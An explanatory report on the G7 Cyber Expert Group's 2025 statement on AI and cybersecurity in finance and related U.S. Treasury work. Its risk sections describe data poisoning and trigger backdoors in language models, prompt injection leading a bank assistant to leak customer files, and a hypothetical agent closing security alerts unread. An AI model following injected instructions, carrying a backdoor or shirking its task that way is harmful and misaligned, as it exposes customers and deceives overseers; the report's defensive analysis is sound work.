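# The G7 Cyber Expert Group's statement on AI and cybersecurity in finance

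## What is the G7 Cyber Expert Group, and what kind of document is its AI statement?

The G7 Cyber Expert Group is a standing working group on cybersecurity in finance. Its members come from the finance ministries, central banks and supervisors of the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and from the European Union. It advises the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors. In September 2025 the group published "Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity", a five-page statement on how AI can help financial firms defend their computer systems, how it can help attackers, and how attackers can exploit weaknesses in AI systems. The statement is not binding, but many of the authorities behind it supervise the firms they addressed it to.

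Financial authorities are finance ministries, central banks, and bank and market supervisors. Financial institutions are the banks, insurers, payment firms, exchanges and other businesses they supervise. The group singled out generative AI and agentic AI in its statement without defining either. Generative AI produces text, images, audio or code. Agentic AI carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a company's internal software. The group did not use the term frontier AI, the common name for the most capable models at a given time.

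### Members, chairs and mandate

According to the Bundesbank's *G7 Cyber Expert Group*, a profile on the website of Germany's central bank, the group dates from 2015, when Germany held the G7 presidency. The U.S. Treasury and the Bank of England have co-chaired it since then and also provide its secretariat. The group's leadership has therefore stayed the same, while the G7 presidency passes to another country every year.

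Treasury's Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection (OCCIP) holds the American seat. When the group released a paper in December 2025, the U.S. Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Publishes Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response* named the co-chairs as Cory Wilson, the Treasury deputy assistant secretary responsible for cybersecurity, and Duncan Mackinnon, the Bank of England's executive director for supervisory risk. The American co-chair used to hold a much higher rank. In 2016, Finextra's *US Treasury and Fed wlecome G-7 agreement on cybersecurity fundamentals* quoted Sarah Bloom Raskin as co-chair when she was deputy secretary, Treasury's second most senior official.

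A country can send several bodies, as Germany does with the Bundesbank, the finance ministry and BaFin, the financial supervisor. Official descriptions of the European seat vary. The British government named the European Central Bank in 2024, while Treasury named the European Union in 2025. The group usually meets five times a year and also uses the meetings to talk with the financial industry. Banca d'Italia's *Riunione del G7 Cyber Expert Group (CEG)* (2026) records one such meeting in Palermo on 9–11 June 2026.

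The Bundesbank describes the group's mandate as permanent, which seems to be a fairly recent change. The U.S. Treasury's *Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen's Virtual Meeting* (2021) records that Yellen endorsed a "renewal" of the mandate at a meeting of G7 ministers and governors in November 2021, which suggests that it then still had an end date. The group reports to those ministers and governors. It leaves rulemaking to its members, who act under their own national laws.

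### What the group produces

The group's best-known output is the Fundamental Elements, a series of short papers setting out non-binding, high-level principles. The first came out in October 2016. The Bundesbank's *G7 countries endorse fundamental elements of cybersecurity* describes how the group received the task of drafting building blocks for cybersecurity strategies in finance, and how the ministers and governors endorsed the result on 7 October, during the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Washington. The text that the G7 (2016) released four days later has eight elements:

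1. **Strategy and framework:** keep a cybersecurity strategy that fits the institution's own risks.
2. **Governance:** settle who is responsible for what, and give those people money, authority and access to the board.
3. **Risk and control assessment:** work out which functions and suppliers matter most, what could go wrong with them, and which safeguards to apply.
4. **Monitoring:** detect incidents quickly and test whether the safeguards work.
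5. **Response:** assess and contain an incident, notify those who need to know, and coordinate with others.
6. **Recovery:** resume operations while repairing the weaknesses that the attackers used.
7. **Information sharing:** pass on reliable information about threats and incidents, inside and outside the sector.
8. **Continuous learning:** review all of this regularly and when events call for it.

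None of this was new to large banks. The trade newspaper American Banker headlined its article *Banks Get (Yet Another) Cybersecurity Framework, This Time from G-7*. Later papers covered narrower subjects. Radmore's *Treasury publishes collection of G7 cyber docs* lists papers on ransomware, suppliers, exercise programmes, penetration testing and how to assess whether cybersecurity measures work. The group first published the paper on suppliers in 2018 and revised it in 2022. According to the U.S. Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Releases New Reports on Ransomware and Third-Party Risk*, the revision added explicit recommendations on monitoring supply chains and identifying suppliers on which the whole system depends. The series also includes the December 2025 paper on collective response to cyber incidents.

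The UK government's *G7 Cyber Expert Group* (2025), a web page that gathers the group's papers, separates the Fundamental Elements series from "one-off publications" such as the AI statement. The group nevertheless asked readers to read the statement together with the series, which helps explain how it could cover so large a subject in five pages. On incident response, for example, the group asked only whether institutions had updated their plans for AI-enhanced attacks and AI-specific incidents. The fifth and sixth elements of 2016 describe what such a plan should contain.

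Besides writing papers, the group runs crisis exercises in which authorities rehearse a joint response to a simulated cyberattack. The U.S. Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Conducts Cross-Border Coordination Exercise in the Financial Sector* describes one from April 2024 with 23 financial authorities, and the U.S. Treasury (2026) announced the completion of another in May 2026.

### The date, and other papers with similar names

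The statement is dated September 2025, with no day given. The US Treasury posted it on its website that month, and ABA Banking Journal's *G7 group issues document on AI benefits, risks to financial system* (2025) reported on it on 25 September. Later dates refer to national republications. HM Treasury posted its copy, *G7 Cyber Expert Group Statement on AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), on 6 October. The Banque de France shared the statement on 17 November in *Déclaration relative à l'intelligence artificielle et à la cybersécurité* (2025), with a link to the US Treasury's copy.

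Two documents from 2024 are easy to mistake for the AI statement. The first is the group's September 2024 statement on quantum computing. The UK government's *G7 Cyber Expert Group recommends action to combat financial sector risks* summarises the concern that quantum computers may, perhaps within a decade, break some of the encryption that protects financial data, including data that attackers intercept now and store for later. The group followed up in January 2026 with a roadmap for moving to encryption that can withstand these computers. The second is a March 2024 report on AI and cybersecurity in finance, which the U.S. Treasury wrote alone, without the G7.

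A second G7 body, the Cybersecurity Working Group, has a similar name and covers some of the same subjects. The G7 set it up in 2024 on the initiative of the Italian presidency, and it first met in Rome that May, according to *The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group*, a page by France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. Its members are national cybersecurity agencies, and its work covers the whole economy, from internet-connected devices to telecommunications. The country holding the G7 presidency leads the group, so ANSSI took over on 1 January 2026. At the group's plenary in Paris on 27 May 2026, the agencies discussed both AI and the transition to quantum-resistant encryption, according to ANSSI's *A look back at the plenary meeting of the working group* (2026). A paper that names Treasury and the Bank of England as chairs comes from the Cyber Expert Group.

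### What force the statement has

The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) said its statement aims to raise awareness and outline "key considerations", and that it "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations". In financial supervision, guidance is a supervisor's published view of how firms can comply with a rule. An expectation is weaker than a law but stronger than advice. Examiners ask about it, and a firm that does things differently usually has to explain why. Because the statement sets neither, it gives examiners nothing to enforce.

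The statement's wording is consistent with its disclaimer. It offers financial institutions seven questions that they "may consider" and offers authorities four strategies on the same terms. The word "should" occurs once, in the sentence about reading the statement together with the Fundamental Elements. The statement ends with a list of eleven outside documents that firms may find useful, most of them voluntary frameworks from bodies such as the U.S. standards institute NIST. Only the European Union's AI Act is binding law, and its legal force comes from the EU, not from the G7 statement.

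The statement is therefore presented as even less authoritative than the Fundamental Elements. Those are also non-binding, but in 2016 the G7 wrote that public authorities could use them to guide regulation and supervision, and ministers and governors endorsed the text. The AI statement carries only the group's name. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2026) repeated the disclaimer word for word in the quantum roadmap, so it is not specific to AI.

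Others have been less careful about the distinction. Banque de France wrote that the document "recommande" (recommends) a series of measures, including the integration of AI risks into existing risk management. The British government had earlier described the 2024 quantum statement as "guidance for the finance sector". One day after HM Treasury posted the AI statement, *G7 statement on AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), from the law firm BCLP, presented it to clients as seven key considerations for financial institutions. BCLP did mention that the statement set no regulatory expectations, but a compliance officer who receives seven points from outside lawyers may well treat them as things to do.

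### Whether such papers change anything

A text without legal force can still give authorities in different countries a common vocabulary, so that a bank operating in several countries does not have to describe the same risk differently in each. It can also give supervisors questions to ask, such as whether a bank's incident plans cover attacks on its AI systems. Supervisors who already have the power to examine how a bank manages its technology need no new law to ask this. Legislators and regulators can also use an agreed international text as a starting point when they later write binding rules.

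The group's earlier work provides some evidence for this last route. The clearest case concerns threat-led penetration testing, in which testers use intelligence about actual threats to imitate real attackers and find out whether an institution can withstand them. The *G7 Fundamental Elements for Threat-Led Penetration Testing* (2018) set out six elements for such tests, from scoping through threat intelligence and the attack itself to a closing phase. Four years later the EU adopted the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), a binding law on how financial firms manage technology risk. DORA requires tests of this kind from the larger and technically more mature firms, and its preamble cites the G7 paper as an example of the "relevant international standards" with which testing should be in line.

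That mention is only modest evidence of influence, because a preamble gives the reasons for a law and creates no duties. The same passage also names TIBER-EU, a testing framework already in use in the EU, and the detailed rules follow that framework closely. The European Commission wrote that its regulation on testing "mirrors the methodology, process and structure" of TIBER-EU. The European Central Bank had published TIBER-EU in May 2018, five months before the G7 paper. Since European central banks belong to the group, the G7 paper may have drawn on European ideas rather than the reverse.

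Britain offers a second case. In 2021 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published *Outsourcing and third party risk management*, a supervisory statement on what it expects of firms that rely on outside suppliers. The PRA wrote that it had "taken into account" several international standards, including the G7 elements on third-party cyber risk. The G7 paper was not binding, but it fed into expectations that British banks have to take seriously. It is hard to tell how much it contributed, because the PRA listed it beside work by the Basel Committee, the Financial Stability Board and the international body of securities regulators. The Bank of England was also, in effect, citing a group that it co-chairs.

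Both cases involve Fundamental Elements rather than one-off statements, so they are an imperfect guide to what the AI statement might do. They do give a sense of the pace, since the PRA's expectations came more than two years after the G7 paper they cited, and DORA came four years after the paper on testing.

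## Which risks does the statement name, and how does each one work?

The G7 Cyber Expert Group wrote three short lists, on defence, attack and the weaknesses of AI systems, with about a sentence per entry. It then discussed the possible implications for supervised firms and the financial system as a whole.

### How AI helps defenders

A bank's computers log far more activity than its staff can read. AI can learn what normal network traffic looks like, flag anything unusual, and adjust defences, such as the filter in front of the bank's website, without waiting for a person. The same approach can detect new patterns of payment fraud. The group also expects AI to catch AI-written phishing emails and the deepfakes (fabricated images, voices or video) that criminals use to pass a bank's identity checks.

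AI can also predict system failures, find flaws in software and suggest which to repair first. It can summarise incidents for the security team and recommend a response. And it can scan financial indicators and public data for signs that one of the bank's suppliers is becoming a risk.

The group did not discuss how well any of this works. For instance, if an anomaly detector wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless events, ten million such events a day produce 1,000 false alarms that someone has to check. Making the detector less sensitive reduces the false alarms but lets more real attacks through.

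### How AI helps attackers

Phishing messages trick people into giving up a password or making a payment. Criminals used to choose between sending the same clumsy message to millions of people and spending days researching one victim. Generative AI weakens that trade-off because it can write a personal message to each of many targets, in good prose and in their own language. It can also clone a voice. A bank clerk might release a transfer after a call from someone who sounds like the finance director. Technical defences can't easily stop this, because nobody has broken into anything and the clerk was entitled to make the payment. Calling back on a known number helps, but it slows down business that customers expect to be quick.

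The statement names automated exploit development as a risk. An exploit is a method of using a software flaw to gain unauthorised access, but the group's description under that heading covers an earlier step, reconnaissance, in which attackers search a network and its software for weak points. The group expects reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial, error and reward, to speed up that search. Banks are exposed because they run a lot of software, some of it old and much of it from outside suppliers. They also have to test a repair before installing it on a system that moves money, whereas attackers can try an exploit immediately. A bank can search its own systems in the same way, but it still has to fix the flaws it finds.

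The group was most tentative about malicious software, or malware, suggesting that AI might produce programs that change as they run so that defences do not recognise them. Older antivirus tools compare files with samples of known malware, so they cannot match a program that keeps rewriting itself. Such malware existed long before generative AI, but AI might help it adjust to the particular defences it encounters and make it available to less skilled criminals. For a bank, the danger is an intruder who stays in the network long enough to reach customer records or payment systems. Defenders can monitor how a program behaves, though malware can also imitate ordinary activity.

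Treasury had covered similar threats in its own report of March 2024. The entries on attacks against AI systems need more explanation.

### How attackers exploit AI systems

The group referred readers to a much longer NIST document on these attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It treats predictive AI, such as a model that scores payments for fraud, separately from generative AI. The group's list has three entries and doesn't separate the two.

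**Data poisoning** is tampering with the data that an AI system learns from or works on. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which routine performance checks usually reveal. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which is harder to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what the attacker wants. In a bank, the obvious target is a fraud model that regularly retrains on recent payments. A criminal who can feed it enough harmless-looking transactions might train it to classify a planned fraud as normal. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar weakness in systems that detect attacks on industrial plants. Those systems also retrain on data from daily operation.

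Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a small amount of bad data can affect a language model even when its training set is very large. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, appeared a month after the group's statement. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned). To the training data they added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. One hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every size, even though they made up just 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

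Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and the biggest commercial models are much larger than the ones tested. In a related experiment, further training on clean data also gradually weakened the backdoor. But Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later, smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. There, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own documents is therefore not safe just because nearly all of them are sound. Filters work best when there is a lot of suspicious data to detect, and they can miss a few well-disguised documents.

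The group's definition of poisoning covers manipulated data "both in training and production", while NIST's definition, by Vassilev and colleagues, covers only training. They classify tampering with the documents that a finished system looks up as a form of prompt injection. The group's broader wording is useful to a bank, which needs to protect both sets of data whatever the attack is called.

**Data leaks** can happen with or without an attacker. An employee who pastes a client's loan file into a public chatbot has disclosed it to another company, perhaps without realising. An attacker can also extract data deliberately, because language models memorise some of their training data and can repeat it when asked the right questions. Vassilev and colleagues report that certain models revealed email addresses at rates above 8%, although they sometimes attached an address to the wrong person.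 Larger models are more likely to repeat text exactly, and an attacker who already knows part of a text can get more of it.

The group mentioned only public AI tools here. A bank's private assistant can also leak data if it has access to a database of client documents, since a user may obtain passages meant for someone else by asking. Such leaks are hard to prevent because the assistant needs to read those documents to be useful. They are also hard to undo. Researchers have tried to make trained models "unlearn" information, but others later recovered some of it.

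**Prompt injection** is input written to make an AI system ignore its instructions or reveal information. The group described it as exploiting "system prompts", the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. This description suggests what NIST calls direct prompt injection, such as a customer typing tricks into a bank's chatbot. In the indirect form, the attacker doesn't use the bank's system directly but hides instructions in a web page, email or attachment for the bank's AI to read. An assistant that sorts customer emails might then forward confidential messages to a stranger. The person harmed is often an innocent user, which is hard to tell from the group's short definition.

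Prompt injection may never have a complete fix. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains why by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving databases commands, and attackers used to slip commands into web forms that should have held only data, such as a name. Developers solved this by making the database treat form input only as data. A language model has no equivalent boundary between commands and data. It receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so an instruction in a customer's letter can carry the same weight as one from the bank.

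David C, who works at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore advises developers to limit the damage. One rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more power than that person. For example, an assistant that reads letters from the public should not be able to make payments, however well it usually behaves. Filters for known phrases offer little protection, because an attacker can always reword the instruction. If a bank cannot accept the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

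The group's three weaknesses omit evasion attacks, which NIST covers at length. In these attacks, someone alters the input to a trained model so that it gives the wrong answer, without having to tamper with its training. Vassilev and colleagues cite ID.me, an American identity-checking service that found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People used masks, deepfakes and images of others to claim unemployment benefits. Prosecutors say a man in New Jersey later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service in a $2.5 million fraud.

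The group did not list evasion as a weakness of AI itself. This omission matters because two of the group's five defensive uses, anomaly detection and fraud detection, depend on models that attackers have strong reason to evade. The group did touch on the problem elsewhere, when it mentioned deepfakes in identity checks and asked whether firms' systems could withstand impersonation.

### Risks to the system as a whole

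Provider concentration is the dependence of many financial institutions on the same few suppliers. The group warned that a serious cyber incident at a widely used AI provider could affect many institutions at once. The severity would depend on how critical the service is and how easily customers can replace it, which the group calls "substitutability".

An invented example shows why both conditions matter. Of 100 banks, 40 use the same AI provider, and a cyberattack takes that provider offline for three days. Half of the 40 can switch to another service, and the rest have to wait until the provider is back online. The table shows how many banks are without the service on each day, in this case and two others. For simplicity, switching takes one full day in all three cases.

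| Invented case | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total bank-days lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No bank can switch | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| Half can switch | 40 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| All can switch | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The totals don't measure the harm. If the service drafts internal memos, 80 lost bank-days are a nuisance. If it screens payments for fraud, then at the start of the second day 20 banks must either hold payments or let them through unchecked. Held payments would also hurt customers of banks that never used the provider. The harm also depends on whether the 20 are small savings banks or the country's largest lenders.

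Being able to switch services doesn't always help. A bank that needs a day to switch gains nothing from it in a four-hour outage. If attackers secretly tamper with the service instead of shutting it down, the bank won't know it has a reason to switch. The replacement may also run on the same cloud provider as the service that failed.

Figures on how much financial firms rely on the same AI suppliers are patchy. In the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of British firms, 75% already used AI. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on the same survey. The top three model providers accounted for 44% of the providers firms named, up from 18% in 2022. But firms rated only about 16% of the AI uses implemented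 by outside suppliers as highly material. This suggests that in 2024 British firms were relying more on the same suppliers, but mostly for things they could do without for a while. That may have changed, and the Bank of England planned a new survey for 2026.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, suggests tracking how much it costs to switch providers and how long it takes. It found little evidence that authorities were examining in depth how easily providers could be replaced. The G7 group thus identified the right things to measure when supervisors mostly had not measured them.

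Concentration can also be hard to see when it occurs further down the supply chain. A bank may buy an AI tool from a small firm that builds on another company's model, which runs on a third company's cloud. The G7 group warned that compromised software libraries, datasets or cloud services could introduce backdoors into a bank's own defences. Inspecting a model is of limited help because it consists largely of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. Vassilev and colleagues note that a backdoor in a ready-made model can remain after the customer fine-tunes it.

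The remaining risks the group names lie mostly inside institutions. Weak human oversight can delay the discovery of an incident, for example when an analyst trusts an AI summary that left out the important alert. This concern is in some tension with the group's praise for defences that respond "at machine speed", because nobody can review each decision at that pace. Poorly governed models may behave unpredictably or get worse with time. For example, a fraud model trained on last year's scams will gradually miss more of this year's.

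Lack of expertise makes these risks worse and also adds to concentration. A Swiss survey cited by the Financial Stability Board found that many smaller institutions relied entirely on outside providers for their AI applications. These institutions are probably also the least able to check what they have bought.

### How well does the scheme hold up?

The group did not rank the risks or give probabilities or data on incidents, so a bank with money for one project cannot tell from the list whether to train its staff against cloned voices or to vet its training data. The group also gave prompt injection and data poisoning about the same space, though the evidence for them is uneven. David C writes that prompt injection attacks are regularly reported in systems that use generative AI, while the findings of Souly and colleagues on poisoning come from experiments.

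The statement says AI "can" generate personalized phishing messages but only "may be able to" create malware that adapts. The difference may reflect less confidence about the malware, though readers had no way of knowing whether it was deliberate. What models and attackers did in 2026 has made the caution look dated.

A more serious gap concerns AI agents that cause harm without any attacker. For example, an agent assigned to reduce a backlog of security alerts might close them unread, even though nobody has poisoned its data or injected a prompt. The group said in its introduction that the growing autonomy of AI brings new cybersecurity risks, but its list of risks mentions agentic AI only as a tool for phishing. The closest it comes to covering this kind of harm is a line about models behaving unpredictably. NIST's taxonomy also deliberately leaves out failures that involve no adversary.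 The Financial Stability Board does discuss "misaligned" AI systems, whose goals or behaviour diverge from what their developers or users intended, but it could not yet offer specific indicators for spotting them.

The statement's lack of probabilities and rankings is defensible. The group set out to raise awareness in five pages that all its members could accept. Estimating probabilities would have required data that hardly anyone had. When the Financial Stability Board surveyed authorities in early 2025, they had no agreed definition of AI, and many found its risks harder to track than its use. Any numbers from the G7 would have been guesses presented as official figures. A single ranking would also have suited few readers, since a bank without a chatbot faces different risks from one that lets AI read its customers' emails.

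That is a good answer on probabilities and rankings. It is a weaker answer on agents, since one more sentence would have been enough to tell banks that an AI system can do damage even when nobody is attacking it.

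## What did the statement recommend, and how does it relate to Treasury's work at home?

The G7 Cyber Expert Group suggested four optional strategies for financial authorities. They could build their own knowledge of AI-specific cybersecurity risks and encourage strong governance with senior leaders involved. They could also work with technology firms, academics and the financial industry to keep track of what AI can do, and include AI risks in existing risk management.

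The other strategies depend on expertise. An examiner who has never heard of prompt injection can't judge a bank's defences against it. Technology companies can explain it, but they also sell the products, so a supervisor needs to know enough to check what they say.

Managing AI through existing risk management is more debatable. A large bank already has people who vet suppliers, test models and defend networks, and a separate AI office could duplicate their work. But some institutions interviewed for the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) said their existing frameworks might not be adequate for generative AI. A bank can check a fraud model's predictions against confirmed fraud, but an AI-written summary of a customer's letter has no single right answer to check against. A bank can probably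 keep its existing process, but it will need to add new tests.

The group also put seven questions to financial institutions. In plain words, they are:

- Does governance keep up with new AI risks?
- Are AI systems secure by design, meaning that developers considered security from the start instead of adding it later?
- Does the institution vet its data sources and track where its data came from?
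- Does it record and review anomalies and unusual cases?
- Can its systems withstand impersonation and AI-enabled fraud?
- Has it updated its incident plans for AI-enhanced attacks and AI-specific incidents?
- How will it secure enough expertise to evaluate and monitor its use of AI?

None of these covers what the institution would do if its AI supplier failed, although the group had warned about provider concentration. The strategies for authorities don't cover it either, but the group's Fundamental Elements on third-party risk do.

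The G7 Cyber Expert Group then listed four next steps for the whole sector: explore AI for cyber defence, update risk frameworks to cover AI's weaknesses, work with technology firms and academia on research and policy, and promote dialogue between the public and private sectors. These steps largely repeat the strategies for authorities. The group set no deadlines, assigned no tasks, and itself promised only to keep advancing dialogue among G7 countries.

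### What a bank would have to do to answer yes

The question about incident plans implies a lot of work. Suppose a bank has an AI assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their files and drafts replies. A criminal hides an instruction in an attachment, and for three weeks the assistant copies parts of other customers' files into its replies.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, uses a similar case to argue that security teams have good plans for ransomware but very few have one for this kind of incident. Ordinary plans assume that a system behaves predictably, a patch can fix the flaw, and the evidence is in familiar places such as system logs, but the bank can't rely on any of this with its assistant.

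Before anything goes wrong, the bank needs to know which AI systems it has, what data they can read and what they can do. It also needs records of the emails the assistant received, the files it opened and the replies it wrote. Without these records, investigators could see that the assistant was running but not whose information it gave away. The records would also contain confidential data, so the bank would have to restrict access and decide how long to keep them.

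Someone also has to recognise the problem as an incident. The employee who handles the first complaint may mistake a reply with a stranger's account details for an ordinary error. Microsoft recommends that firms add AI-specific harms to their incident categories and give each stage of the response an owner and a trigger for escalation. In this case, the firm might require staff to report any reply containing another customer's data to the security team the same day.

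The plan must name the people who can restrict the assistant or switch it off, including at night. They might cut its access to customer files and let it keep drafting simple replies. If they shut it down completely, the bank needs enough employees who can answer the emails themselves. If a supplier runs the assistant, the contract should require the supplier to help and to preserve its own records.

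Repair may mean narrowing the assistant's permissions and then repeating the attack to see if it still works. One failed attempt is weak evidence that the repair worked, because a language model can respond differently to the same text. If each attempt is independent and has a one in 20 chance of success, there is still a 60% chance that ten attempts will all fail. The bank would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

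The plan also has to cover informing customers and the supervisor. Staff should practise it in a tabletop exercise, where they talk through their response to an invented crisis. The group's question also covers AI-enhanced attacks, such as a cloned voice ordering a transfer. For these, the bank needs a quick way to stop a payment and check who asked for it.

The group did not describe what an adequate update would contain, so a bank can answer yes whether it has done all this or only added one sentence about AI to its old plan.

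### Treasury's report of March 2024

Treasury had published much more detailed advice for American institutions 18 months before the G7 statement. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development and use of AI. The order gave Treasury 150 days to report on best practices for managing AI-specific cybersecurity risks in finance. Treasury's cybersecurity office, OCCIP, led the work, according to the press release quoted in beSpacific's *Treasury Releases Report on Managing AI Specific Cybersecurity Risks in Financial Sector*. Treasury released the report on 27 March 2024, a day before the deadline.

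OCCIP relied on 42 interviews in late 2023 with financial institutions of all sizes, trade associations, technology companies and consultants. Treasury cautioned that the findings reflected the participants' perceptions and were not an authoritative assessment of how firms used AI. The participants included Microsoft, Google Cloud and Nvidia, which sell AI or the computing power used to run it.

Treasury expected attackers to have the advantage at first, because they could outpace and outnumber their targets. But many experts thought that banks could manage most AI-related cyber risks the same way as other IT risks. Until then, most successful attacks had relied on deception and impersonation. In one case, fraudsters reportedly posed as a company's chief financial officer and tricked an employee in Hong Kong into transferring $25 million.

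The interviews also showed a growing gap between large and small firms. One firm had about 400 employees working on AI for fraud prevention, while smaller firms said they depended entirely on suppliers. Treasury later asked for public comments on AI in finance, and respondents raised the same problem, according to its *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*.

The lack of shared fraud data widened the gap between large and small institutions. A model learns to recognise fraud from past cases, and large banks have more cases to train on. One large firm estimated that models trained on its own records had halved its fraud. Treasury thought criminals would turn to smaller institutions, which had neither the data nor the money to build such models. American firms had shared information about cyber threats through an industry centre since 1999, but had no similar centre for fraud data.

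These findings describe the industry in late 2023, when most of the firms interviewed were still cautious about generative AI. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the policy behind the report, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The report was already out, so the revocation did not undo it. Trump then signed Executive Order 14179, on which the administration based its AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*. Treasury presented its next set of tools as support for that plan.

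### From ten next steps to six resources

Treasury announced those tools on 18 February 2026 in *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI*, promising six resources by the end of the month. They came from the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group, a partnership between a committee of regulators and an industry council. According to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*, a Treasury official chairs the committee, which has 18 federal and state members, and the council has more than 70 member organisations, including JPMorganChase and Mastercard.

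Two resources appeared on 19 February, and the rest came out late. ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026) reported on 26 March that the industry council had released the final four. The article describes papers on fraud, identity and explainability (a firm's ability to account for a model's output). It does not mention a document on data labelling that Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm, includes in its list. The total is six if the two papers on identity count as one.

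Treasury had ended its 2024 report with ten next steps, and six of those subjects reappear in the 2026 resources.

| Subject of the 2024 next step | What Treasury planned in 2024 | Resource on the subject in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common AI vocabulary | Develop one with regulators and industry | AI Lexicon |
| Gap between large and small firms | Talk to major suppliers and trade associations | None |
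| Fraud data | Improve sharing of Treasury's own data | Paper on AI-enhanced fraud |
| Regulation of AI | Map existing and expected rules | None |
| NIST's AI risk framework | Help NIST set up a working group on finance | Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework |
| Data supply chains | Explore best practices and "nutrition labels" for AI | Document on data labelling |
| Explainability | Study it further | Paper on explainability |
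| Skills | No specific action | None |
| Digital identity | Monitor new systems and support standards | Two papers on identity |
| International coordination | Keep working with foreign counterparts | None |

Some of these matches are loose. In 2024 Treasury wanted firms to have more fraud data for training their models, but the 2026 fraud paper is mostly about staff education, controls and responses to deepfakes. The gap between firms did get some attention, since Treasury said it had designed the whole set with small and mid-sized institutions in mind. Treasury did not mention the 2024 report in either of its February announcements.

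The AI Lexicon lists definitions taken from existing standards, government documents and academic work. Participants in the 2024 interviews disagreed even about what "artificial intelligence" meant, and some complained that suppliers' descriptions didn't match how their products worked. Banks don't have to use the definitions, but sharing them can help when a bank negotiates a contract, for instance if a supplier has promised to report every change to its "AI system".

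The much larger Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework adapts a general framework from NIST to finance. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, co-wrote the finance version. Its core is a table of 230 control objectives, the results a firm's policies and safeguards should achieve.

KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) explains how an institution can use the table. The institution first fills in a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages, depending on how widely it uses AI and for what. In the earliest stage 21 objectives apply, and in the last all 230 do. The 230 objectives fall under NIST's four headings, with 81 under Govern, 47 under Map, 59 under Measure and 43 under Manage.

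Under Measure 2.10.1, for example, the institution examines the privacy risks of its AI systems, documents the results, and sets up ways to manage risks and incidents such as data breaches, according to a summary in Illinois Lawyer Now (2026). The bank with the email assistant would have to write down that the assistant could show one customer's file to another, and decide in advance how to respond if it did.

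### How the statement and Treasury's tools are connected

The same people worked on the G7 statement and Treasury's domestic efforts. OCCIP led the 2024 report and holds the American seat on the G7 group. Cory Wilson, whom Treasury named as the group's co-chair in December 2025, also spoke for Treasury when it announced the six resources two months later.

Treasury also mentioned the G7 group in its 2024 report. Section 6.10, on international coordination, says the group will keep monitoring AI and "develop additional lines of effort where it identifies cybersecurity gaps". The AI statement fits that plan, though Treasury had not promised one.

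The two documents also share advice, including security by design, tracking where data comes from, stronger defences against impersonation, and training. At least five of the eleven items on the statement's reading list appear in the 2024 report, one of them in an earlier edition.

The statement still differs from Treasury's report. The group left the report off its reading list, and the two documents' lists of attacks on AI differ. The group omitted evasion and model extraction (copying a model by querying it many times), both of which Treasury listed, but included prompt injection, which Treasury had not made a separate category.

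Treasury did not present the six resources as a way of carrying out the G7 statement either. The identity papers took 18 months, according to CFOtech's *Banks issue warning over AI-powered identity fraud risks* (2026), so work on them must have started around the autumn of 2024, a year before the statement. KPMG's partial list of the framework's sources includes a G7 toolkit on AI in the public sector, but not the Cyber Expert Group's statement. The evidence indicates that the same office and official were involved in both the statement and the resources, and that the two give similar advice, but not that one derives from the other.

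### Are the recommendations too general?

The seven questions don't tell a bank's security manager what to do, partly because the group wrote for firms of every size under several legal systems. Treasury's interviews in 2024 suggested that a single text would not suit everyone even within one country. Several participants thought that smaller institutions might benefit from more detailed guidance, while larger ones typically preferred flexibility.

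Treasury's framework supplies some of the missing detail. American Banker reports that it calls for a central inventory of AI systems, defined roles for human oversight, and a way to shut down systems that perform inconsistently. The bank with the email assistant would need all of these. Measure 2.10.1 is still fairly general, but a reference guide gives five sample controls for each objective, with examples of evidence that they work. The guide is more than 400 pages long, according to *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, an article by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

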